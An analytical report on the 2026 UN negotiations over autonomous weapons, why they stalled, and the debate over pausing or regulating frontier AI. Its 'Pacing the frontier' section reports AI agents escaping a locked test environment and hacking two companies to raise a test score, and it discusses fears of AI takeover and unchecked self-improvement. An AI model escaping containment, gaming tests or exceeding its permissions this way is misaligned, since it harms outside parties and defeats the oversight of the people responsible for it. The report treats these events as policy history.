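Løvold (2026) follows the majority's text draft by draft in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. The draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law and would add rules only "where necessary".

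On Friday afternoon a new draft mentioned a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what this meant, since the Convention is itself a framework. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. That evening Reuters reported that the talks had run past their deadline and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026).

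Treaty supporters then made a series of concessions on the legal form. They replaced the framework protocol with a plain protocol, and then with an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol". That presumption was then dropped, and at about two o'clock on Saturday morning delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This was close to what Britain, France and Germany had wanted, and it did not commit anyone to a treaty.

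Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the Convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone, and members could agree.

Løvold relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, and Lex International's founder, Beatrice Fihn, criticised the result, so the account may be harsh on the objectors. Other reports match its outline but divide the blame differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure, while Jurist names both Russia and the United States. The United States had argued in writing against any binding text, which was enough to rule out Schialer's protocol. But Løvold names only Russia as resisting the weaker two o'clock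 version. The Americans may have been willing to accept it, or they may not have needed to object while Russia was doing so.

Delegates argued that night mostly about legal form. They spent hours on whether to call the result a protocol or an instrument, and no one is reported to have proposed a list of weapons to forbid. They turned to content only at the end, and only in general terms, when Russia rejected a text for mentioning prohibitions at all. Campaigners and lawyers had argued for years over missile defence and drones that hunt people, but those disputes hardly affected the final bargaining.

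### What the members decided

The Group of Experts will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument on autonomous weapons, by consensus and without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of the law of war apply to the weapons and how states should carry them out. The Group will also consider whether states need to codify that law or develop it further. In its report to the 2028 annual meeting, the Group must recommend the text's legal nature and form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

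The Group will meet in Geneva for ten days a year. The 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the chair will brief the annual meeting of 10 to 12 November. Members estimated that ten days of meetings would cost $348,700, and they added one full-time post to the Convention's small support staff. They formally endorsed the September elements, which gives the Group a starting text.

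This goes further than the mandate from the failed 2021 review conference, when members asked the Group only to elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they have asked for the instrument itself. Its legal form, which they left vague in 2021, is still undecided, but the Group must now recommend one by a set date.

The verb, however, is still "elaborate", as in 2021, which does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee wrote one. But governments had named a convention as the goal before that work began, and they have not done so here. The Group must also adopt its report by consensus, so a single member can block any recommendation for a protocol.

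The decision sets the deadline Schialer proposed and the number of meeting days the United States proposed. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, but that is more accurate for Russia. The United States had asked members to settle on a non-binding text and allow five years for it, and got neither.

### A step forward or a diluted mandate

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) presents the decision as the start of a path towards an international agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might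 see the glass as half full or half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

Switzerland had been more critical in 2021. Speaking for a group of states, the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2021) said the way the Group's work had ended "disappointed us deeply". The 2026 outcome was better, but Switzerland was also presiding this time and had a reputation to protect.

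The Campaign called the new mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. The Campaign objected particularly to the delay in prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. Max Tegmark called the decision "an empty agreement". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), a law professor's report from Lausanne, was similarly critical. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government had co-sponsored the one-year proposal, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

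The Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). It took some encouragement from the very large majority that had spoken for negotiations, which it regarded as a strong signal. According to its working paper, the wording mattered so much because the Group had agreed only on general principles of the law of war, not on any prohibitions or restrictions. The Red Cross still wanted two bans that the September text lacked, one on weapons that target people and a widely supported one on unpredictable weapons.

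The Swiss description is fair when the new mandate is compared with those of 2021 and 2023, and the Campaign's is fair when it is compared with what the majority wanted on Monday. Nothing in the new mandate makes the two missing bans more likely. Treaty supporters could have vetoed it, as the Campaign had advised, but the Group would then have had no mandate at all, which would have suited opponents of a treaty better than supporters.

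Several advocates now want to take the issue outside the Convention. Before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other governments to prepare a parallel process modelled partly on the landmine treaty. She said it would be very surprising if Russia and the United States accepted legal limits in Geneva.

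## Whether the split caused the deadlock

Supporters of a treaty agreed with one another more in November 2026 than at any time since 2013, but they still could not get a mandate to negotiate one. The Campaign had adopted the two-part approach and was asking governments to negotiate from a draft that lacked the Campaign's main prohibition. If the disagreement between ban advocates and regulation advocates had been the obstacle, the talks should have progressed as it faded. They did progress slightly, since each new mandate required a little more of the Group of Experts than the last, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" even though most delegations wanted it.

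The effect of earlier agreement is harder to judge, partly because either side could have given way. Governments that preferred a voluntary declaration could have joined the demand for binding rules, or campaigners could have settled for the declaration. The table gives a judgement on each of the four main decisions.

| Decision | Result | Had the two sides agreed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2016** | A Group of Experts with a mandate to discuss | Almost no change | Only 19 states wanted a ban, few others had firm views, and opponents would accept talks and nothing more |
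| **2019** | Eleven non-binding principles | Much the same text in Geneva, with a small chance of separate treaty talks elsewhere | The United States and Russia rejected even a declaration, but France and Germany could have led talks without them |
| **2021** | No mandate to negotiate | Still no treaty mandate, perhaps a voluntary code | At least five states opposed binding rules, but the United States was offering a code |
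| **2026** | Two years to write an instrument, legal form open | Hardly any change | Most of the two sides had already agreed, and Russia still refused |

The split may have hurt treaty supporters' chances of starting separate talks in 2019. Citing research on how new norms spread, Rosert and Sauer put the critical mass at about a third of all states, including influential ones, and the Campaign then had the support of 30 states. France and Germany would have added more influence than numbers, and either could have paid for a conference. But France had ruled out new law and Germany did not want to act without France, so both would have had to change policy as well as tactics. Separate talks before the pandemic were therefore possible but unlikely.

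For the two sides to agree in 2021, the ban advocates would have had to drop their demand for a treaty and back the American code of conduct. Russia could still have vetoed the code, and the United States launched a similar declaration on its own in 2023 without that concession.

### Rival explanations

Campaigners usually blame the consensus rule. If they are right, talks under the Convention should also stall on other weapons, and forums without a veto should make more progress. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide by Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, which co-wrote *Losing Humanity*, reports that Russia has also blocked discussion of the Convention's protocol on incendiary weapons. Russia had no split between ban and regulation advocates over autonomy to exploit in that case.

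But forums without a veto have not got much further. The General Assembly can outvote any government, yet it has never opened negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty, and opposition from some states prevented a second round of consultations in New York in 2026. Even under the consensus rule, members adopted the laser protocol in 1995 and a definition of autonomous weapons in 2026. The rule explains how a few governments can stop a treaty in Geneva, but not why they want to, or why the others have not written one elsewhere.

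Another explanation is that the United States and Russia expect the weapons to be useful. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from Paul Scharre's think tank, CNAS, argues that the success of arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. They want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. They can make it work when the rule is clear, armies can obey it in battle, countries can see whether their rivals are obeying, and few countries have to agree.

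In this account, a weapon's usefulness matters most to whether governments give it up. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, but governments kept nuclear weapons and have mostly stopped using gas. Usefulness is not the only factor, since gas is still somewhat useful for forcing enemy troops to fight in masks. The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose work the study draws on, adds that weapons already integrated into armed forces tend to be harder to regulate.

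Autonomous weapons do badly on most of these counts. They are expected to be fast and hard to jam, many countries can build them, and nobody can see from outside whether a drone's software selects its own targets. If military interest explains the deadlock, we would expect the leading powers to give up weapons they do not need and resist limits on weapons they do need, whatever the forum or legal form. That fits the American retreat on blinding lasers and the late cuts to the September 2026 text. It also fits Russia's argument at the review conference where, according to JURIST, Russia cited a working paper's position that the Group of Experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

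Military interest explains the timing less well. The United States became more and then less willing to cooperate as its presidents changed, but the weapons' military value did not rise and fall with those changes. Military interest probably limited what any American government would sign, while domestic politics determined how cooperative each one was within that limit. Sauer also points to the general decline of arms control, which he calls a "winter" and which made every government warier of giving up a weapon its rivals might keep.

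In the early years, the standard explanation for the deadlock was the difficulty of defining autonomy. Horowitz and Macdonald pointed out that governments had agreed to ban landmines before defining them, but thought that autonomous weapons would almost certainly need a definition first because the category was so broad. This suggests that a definition would allow negotiations to proceed. In 2021, Sauer accepted that confusion over terms had hampered the first two or three years of talks, but he argued that the missing definition was not holding them up and that some governments complained about it to justify delay.

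The events of 2026 support Sauer, since the new definition did not win over Russia or the United States. Verification remains an underlying problem. CNAS points out that a government could change a weapon's software as soon as the inspectors left, much faster than it could build more missiles. A government that distrusts its rivals therefore has a good reason to refuse a treaty even when everyone agrees on what it covers. However, the published accounts of the last night's bargaining do not mention verification, so it probably mattered less there than unwillingness to accept limits.

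### What earlier bans suggest about the two demands

The CNAS study gives ban advocates some support, finding that complete bans, such as those on gas and blinding lasers, have generally held better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. For example, governments in the early twentieth century tried to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, but abandoned both limits in wartime. The two-part approach relies heavily on rules of this kind, such as limits on area and duration. Adopting that approach made campaigners' demand easier for governments to accept, but it may also have made violations of a future treaty more likely.

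The landmine and cluster munitions treaties suggest a way around this. Both state the prohibition in absolute terms and put the exceptions in the definitions, where they weaken the message less. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could work the same way. The ban on all autonomous weapons that Human Rights Watch first proposed would have needed so many exceptions that this method might not have worked.

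CNAS also advises governments to focus on a new weapon's purpose when they regulate it early, because they will probably guess wrong about the technical details. The laser protocol did this by banning lasers designed to blind. In September 2026, delegates in Geneva instead defined autonomous weapons by what a system can do. Their wording may still hold up over time, because "selecting" a target does not depend on any particular technology.

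The study on legal form gives neither side much support, because it concludes that an agreement's legal status has had little or no effect on whether states kept it. Governments broke binding treaties by using gas in the First World War, but they have kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, whose members restrict exports that could help others make chemical or biological weapons. In wartime, the main restraint on armies was fear that the enemy would retaliate in kind.

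If that is right, delegates spent much of the last night of the 2026 conference on the agreement's form, which matters less than its content. Treaty supporters can reply that campaigners and courts can hold a government to a treaty after it changes its mind, as the American government did in 2025. The study measures restraint among rivals, and a small or cautious state may take its legal obligations more seriously than the great powers in these examples. Even so, ban and regulation advocates could have gained from arguing less about form and more about which weapons to forbid.

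### The case for leaving Geneva

The last rival explanation for the deadlock is that the Campaign chose to stay in the Convention. Charli Carpenter noted after the 2021 conference that the landmine and cluster munitions campaigners had each left after one failed review conference. The campaign against autonomous weapons had by then stayed for two conference cycles and has now stayed for a third.

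In World Politics Review, Carpenter explained why repeated failure could still be useful. Governments organise and pay for treaty conferences, so campaigners must recruit some of them first. A review conference is where the diplomats who work on such weapons gather. Carpenter cites the political scientist Margarita Petrova's finding that stigmatising the states that use their veto is an important step towards a new norm. Once enough governments are frustrated, one of them offers to host separate talks under majority rules.

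Carpenter gave three reasons why the campaign had taken longer than earlier ones. First, the pandemic had stopped the informal meetings in corridors and cafés where much of the persuading happens. Second, the harm was still speculative and no great power was leading the effort, whereas Russia had pushed for some earlier bans on weapons not yet in wide use. Third, activists disagreed about what to ban and why. Only the last reason concerns the split, and Carpenter thought it slowed the campaign and helped its opponents, but did not treat it as the main cause.

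The counterargument is that a treaty without the major powers would bind few of the states that use the weapons. CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who says that if most states ratify a ban but the states that produce and use the weapons do not, "it would be difficult to argue that the ban is successful." Her point applies strongly here. Israel makes the Harpy, Türkiye the Kargu and Russia the Lancet, a small attack drone, and all three governments have opposed binding rules. Ukraine, which also makes attack drones, abstained on the 2024 resolution.

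Carpenter answered that such treaties also change the behaviour of states that never sign. Landmines are a good example, because several governments outside the treaty banning them have largely stopped using them. Nuclear weapons are a weaker example. Carpenter suggested it was perhaps no coincidence that the five permanent members of the Security Council declared in January 2022 that nobody could win a nuclear war, less than a year after the treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect. But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already said the same in 1985, before any such treaty existed.

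The landmine treaty has also lost support among the states that feel most exposed. Five members have left it, and the International Human Rights Clinic also lists Lithuania's departure from the cluster munitions treaty and Ukraine's July 2025 suspension of the landmine treaty, a suspension it calls unlawful. All of these countries are close to Russia, which never joined either treaty. Members of a ban on autonomous weapons might also leave, starting with those near a well-armed state that hasn't joined.

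This weakens the argument for a separate treaty but does not defeat it. According to the same guide, 94 members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly keep such weapons out of many armies and police forces, even if it did nothing to stop Russia.

Carpenter's forecast has so far been wrong about the place, since governments kept meeting in Geneva, and its main point is untested. By November 2026 treaty supporters had more than the third of states that Rosert and Sauer thought necessary. They still had no government willing to lead, which Carpenter had said was missing. Carpenter's candidates included Austria, Germany and New Zealand. Austria came closest to leading with its 2024 conference in Vienna, then took the issue back to the General Assembly. The Campaign's decision to stay therefore looks more like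 a result of having no leader than a cause of the deadlock.

### Whether the demand for a ban helped the moderates

Ban advocates could have affected the talks without winning a ban. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's more extreme members on its moderates the "radical flank effect". It may be positive, because a moderate demand looks reasonable beside an extreme one, or negative, because the public judges everyone by the extremists. Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes a positive effect among climate groups, where disruptive protests can raise support for more moderate organisations. Studies of real movements have sometimes found such an effect, but they cannot easily establish causation, because a group may also turn radical in response to a moderate rival's success.

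Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tried to solve this with two online experiments involving 2,772 people. In the larger one, each participant first read about a climate group. Some read that it wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and others that it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. Its methods also differed between versions, from peaceful marches and teach-ins to damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

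The first group's violence increased support for the moderate group, which averaged 73.2 points when the first group was violent and 69.3 when it was peaceful. The first group's demand made no detectable difference. When that group was peaceful, support for the moderates averaged 68.4 if it wanted to phase out fossil fuels over 15 years and 70.2 if it wanted to end their use within a year, a gap that chance could easily produce. The other experiment, on animal rights, had a similar result, except that a radical demand made people identify slightly more with the moderates without supporting them more. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast may have been exaggerated because participants read about the two groups in quick succession.

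Other studies disagree even about the effects of radical protest methods. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) studied the British group Just Stop Oil, whose members blocked the M25 motorway around London. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil supported Friends of the Earth more strongly. However, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a survey experiment with 8,001 people in France, found no benefit for moderates. Reading about blocked transport or damaged infrastructure lowered support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme protests led to larger drops.

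Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests damaged the activists' image but not support for the wider cause.

The Campaign resembled the peaceful group with a radical demand in the experiments, since it published reports and lobbied diplomats without using violence. Based on the experimental evidence, its call for a ban should have neither helped nor harmed regulation advocates much, at least with the public. Diplomats may respond differently because they know the subject and bargain over texts, and nobody has run an experiment on them.

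There are some signs that the call for a ban influenced governments between the two camps. German coalition agreements have called for a ban since 2013, the year the Campaign launched, and in 2018 President Emmanuel Macron said he was "dead against" autonomous weapons. Neither government then pressed for a treaty, so the call seems to have changed what leaders said sooner than what their diplomats would negotiate.

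Support for binding rules grew fastest after the Campaign softened its demand. In 2019, when it adopted the two-part approach, it listed only 30 states in favour of a ban. Four years later it counted 100 in favour of new law. The two counts measure different things, and the war in Ukraine also drew attention to the subject, but the increase is consistent with ban advocates having moved towards the middle at least as much as states in the middle moved towards them. Sauer argued in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) that it was time for a ban. By 2021 he deliberately wrote "regulation" instead, because he expected any new law to require human control rather than prohibit a category of weapons.

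The call for a total ban also made binding restrictions look moderate, but it did the same for a voluntary code like the one the United States offered in 2021. The call probably did help make a treaty with restrictions respectable, since it put the subject before governments in the first place, but there is little evidence that it helped binding rules more than voluntary ones.

### The record of use in war

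While governments argued, armies bought and used more weapons with some ability to find their own targets. It is much less certain how many of these weapons have attacked people without a human choosing the target.

The best-known case is from Libya, where forces allied with the UN-recognised government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. In March 2021 the UN Security Council's panel of experts on Libya listed the Turkish Kargu-2 drone among the weapons used against the retreating convoys. It described the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon and wrote that such weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone in that fighting. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone attacks only when an operator orders it to.

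The evidence from Ukraine is similar but more plentiful. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems that use AI or operate without a crew, and classifies 14 of them as deployed by 2024. They include the Kargu, Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout quadcopter. "Deployed" means that armed forces have the system, and the list also covers software such as Israel's Lavender, which helps people choose targets. Russia has used the Lancet widely, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues say only that it "reportedly" includes autonomous targeting. They add that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-run attacks depending on the mission, so its wreckage may not reveal whether a person or the AI chose the target.

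Observers disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already being used in Ukraine. Blanchard writes that they are causing daily casualties there and are "no longer science fiction but a battlefield reality". In May 2026, the International Human Rights Clinic treated the armed drones used in Ukraine and the targeting software used in Gaza as warnings of an impending threat from autonomous weapons. Much of the difference comes from how autonomous weapons are defined. With many drones in Ukraine, a pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. Such a drone is not autonomous under the reading of the definition that the chair gave delegates in September 2026, because the pilot has selected the target, but a drone that its crew sends to look for any tank in an area would be.

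The oldest and clearest example is the Harpy, which Israel has had since the late 1980s. Nobody disputes that it can find and attack radars without supervision. It attracts less alarm because its targets are machines that emit a detectable signal.

Horowitz and Macdonald had expected the lack of casualties to hold the campaign back, but reports of use have done little to help it, since a wound does not show whether a person or a machine chose the target. Use has also given armies more to lose from a ban. In 2022 CNAS suggested that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, with or without AI, which resembles the size limit that Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark had discussed in 2019. Few armies depended on such weapons then, but Russia and Ukraine now use them in enormous numbers, and neither is likely to accept a limit while the war lasts.

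## The dispute over banning, pausing or regulating frontier AI

The Future of Life Institute has organised open letters in both disputes. In 2015 it collected researchers' signatures for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In March 2023 it asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and none did. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, hosted the private meeting where participants considered banning only small weapons. Stuart Russell, who took part, founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which in 2025 helped launch a campaign for international limits on AI. Otherwise the two disputes mostly involve different people. The argument about frontier AI takes place mainly among companies, American legislators and safety researchers, and diplomats have a small part in it.

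### Stopping development

In October 2025 the institute published a short statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. More than 800 public figures signed at first, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the total above 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. It did not propose who would enforce the prohibition, or how anyone would recognise that a model still in training was about to become superintelligent.

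Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to act much earlier. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country made it. The campaign group PauseAI holds street protests for an international pause on training the most powerful models. ControlAI, which also wants to prohibit superintelligence, mostly lobbies politicians.

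Under one detailed plan for a halt, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computing power used in any training run. Because the two governments do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were used for. Members would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, but people could keep today's models. The limits on training would probably be easier to enforce than the limits on research, because training takes a great many chips.

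### Drawing red lines

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025, with The Future Society and Russell's centre as partners. More than 200 people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The UN Secretary-General had already set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

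The organisers gave examples without endorsing any of them, and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some restrict what people may do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Others restrict what developers may build, such as systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, or systems that cannot be shut down immediately.

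The organisers left out the word "extinction" because most of the heads of state and organisations would have refused to sign. They warned instead about losing "meaningful human control", the phrase that Article 36 had introduced to the weapons talks. When a reader of the announcement asked why superintelligence was not itself a red line, an organiser answered that the limit on self-improvement would cover its precursors. The reader was not convinced, because companies already use AI throughout their research, and a person who merely rubber-stamps an AI's decisions might not slow it down much. Peter Asaro had made nearly the same complaint about weapons operators who approve targets scrolling past them.

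The organisers hoped governments would endorse some red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and open treaty negotiations by the end of the year. Governments have not concluded any such agreement.

### Pacing the frontier

Support for slowing down spread inside the companies after a security incident. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

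A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, listed 1,324 signatories soon afterwards, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for a way to slow down if that ever became necessary. The signatories did not ask anybody to slow down yet.

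Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further that autumn in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could misbehave together. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet, and argued that an extra year or two of safety research on today's models could greatly reduce the danger.

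In November he set out principles for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build it first and everyone would lose its benefits. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, goes through the five:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
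- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

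The speed limit might be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic has put off training its next model from November to January. It also already waits 14 days voluntarily, less than a quarter of the shortest period it wants for everyone. That gap supports Amodei's argument that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, because a single defector can put the public at risk.

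OpenAI published its own plan, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The measure would be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not set a first limit, name an inspector or specify a penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic are the companies that agree most about pacing, but they disagree about how to measure it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with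 Anthropic's own scores and an offer to cooperate, though he thought perplexity was easy to game.

Five state legislators who sponsored the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York urged AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with outsiders checking compliance, because they thought governments were likely to move too slowly (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They did not want the agreement to replace legislation. Amodei doubts that companies can reach such an agreement by themselves, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

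### Resilience instead of restraint

Another group thinks that both the companies and their strongest critics pay too much attention to the models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously without resembling a new species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they founded a research organisation in November.

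They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI might find new drugs much faster, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials, so reformers should ask how to make testing safer and quicker. They accept that slowing development can gain time, but they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding misuse and accidents. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence.

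Kapoor and his colleagues disagree with Amodei mostly about recursive self-improvement. They acknowledge that AI is improving rapidly at tasks with checkable answers, but they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. If that gap lasts for years, institutions may have time to adapt. If it closes within months, as Amodei fears, resilience will come too late to be the main defence, and it would be risky to rely on a test of agents that developers keep replacing with better ones.

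Even so, the two sides have found policies they both support. In November 2025 Kapoor, Narayanan and the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years, published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). They agreed on transparency from developers, independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself, and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. Like the 2019 roadmap on weapons, the article showed that experts with opposed forecasts could agree on a list of measures.

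### Opposition to strong regulation

At the UN in September 2026, Donald Trump gave the main argument against restraint, that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Amodei responds to the worry about China by arguing that the United States can slow its companies safely if it also stops China from buying advanced chips, renting computing power or stealing American models. This depends on the controls working, so a government that doubted them would have reason to refuse the slowdown.

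The White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was trying to shape rules to hold back its competitors. Testing and audits cost a small company proportionately more, though the framework Anthropic published in June exempts developers below a size threshold. The charge fits the proposed waiting period less well, because the company with the best new model would lose the most by waiting. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in National Review, Terry (2026) wrote that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That describes Washington better than the industry, since OpenAI published its own proposal for limits on the same day as Amodei's essay.

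OpenAI's leaders have also supported opponents of regulation. Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for industry-friendly policies, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Other companies and developers mainly want to protect open models, whose trained weights anyone can download. In July they signed a letter defending open-source AI. Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never advocated a ban on open models.

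Sinha rejects the terms of the debate. He argues that people who warn of rogue superintelligence and people who promise utopia both treat software as a mythical being and distract lawmakers from regulating the computer systems people already use.

### Content and enforcement

The grid of content and legal form needs another column for frontier AI, because many of the proposals are for national laws.

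| What the rules forbid | By treaty | By national law | By voluntary promise, or no new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, or any more powerful model** | PauseAI; Yudkowsky and Soares | ControlAI, as a first step | Nobody's main aim |
| **Some systems, uses or speeds** | The Global Call | Amodei | OpenAI's capability limits; the state legislators' interim agreement |
| **Little or nothing new** | Nobody's main aim | Disclosure laws in California and New York | Sacks |

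Two of the positions do not fit the split between banning and regulating. The employees who signed the July letter asked for the tools to set a limit but did not propose one. Kapoor and his colleagues mostly want institutions to adapt, and few of their proposals forbid anything.

People in the middle row disagree mainly about enforcement. The organisers of the Global Call and Amodei would both forbid AI that improves itself without human involvement or permission. The organisers want a treaty and an international inspectorate, while Amodei would start with American law. OpenAI's leaders would begin with an agreement among companies. They do not object to enforcement in principle, since Altman and Pachocki had called in June for an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

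The dispute between the top and middle rows is about what to forbid. Amodei would let a company train its next, more capable model after the checks and the wait, and PauseAI would not. The superintelligence statement is harder to place because its prohibition, like OpenAI's limits, is conditional. The statement and OpenAI's plan differ in what happens while experts disagree. Under the statement, nobody could build superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could go ahead once it had shown adequate safeguards, but Altman and Brockman have not said who would decide what counts as adequate. Wendell Wallach's plan for weapons and the 2019 roadmap differed on the same point.

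### Whether to build a mass movement

Safety advocates also argue about tactics. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, the policy analyst Anton Leicht warns funders and established organisations to stay away from popular campaigning.

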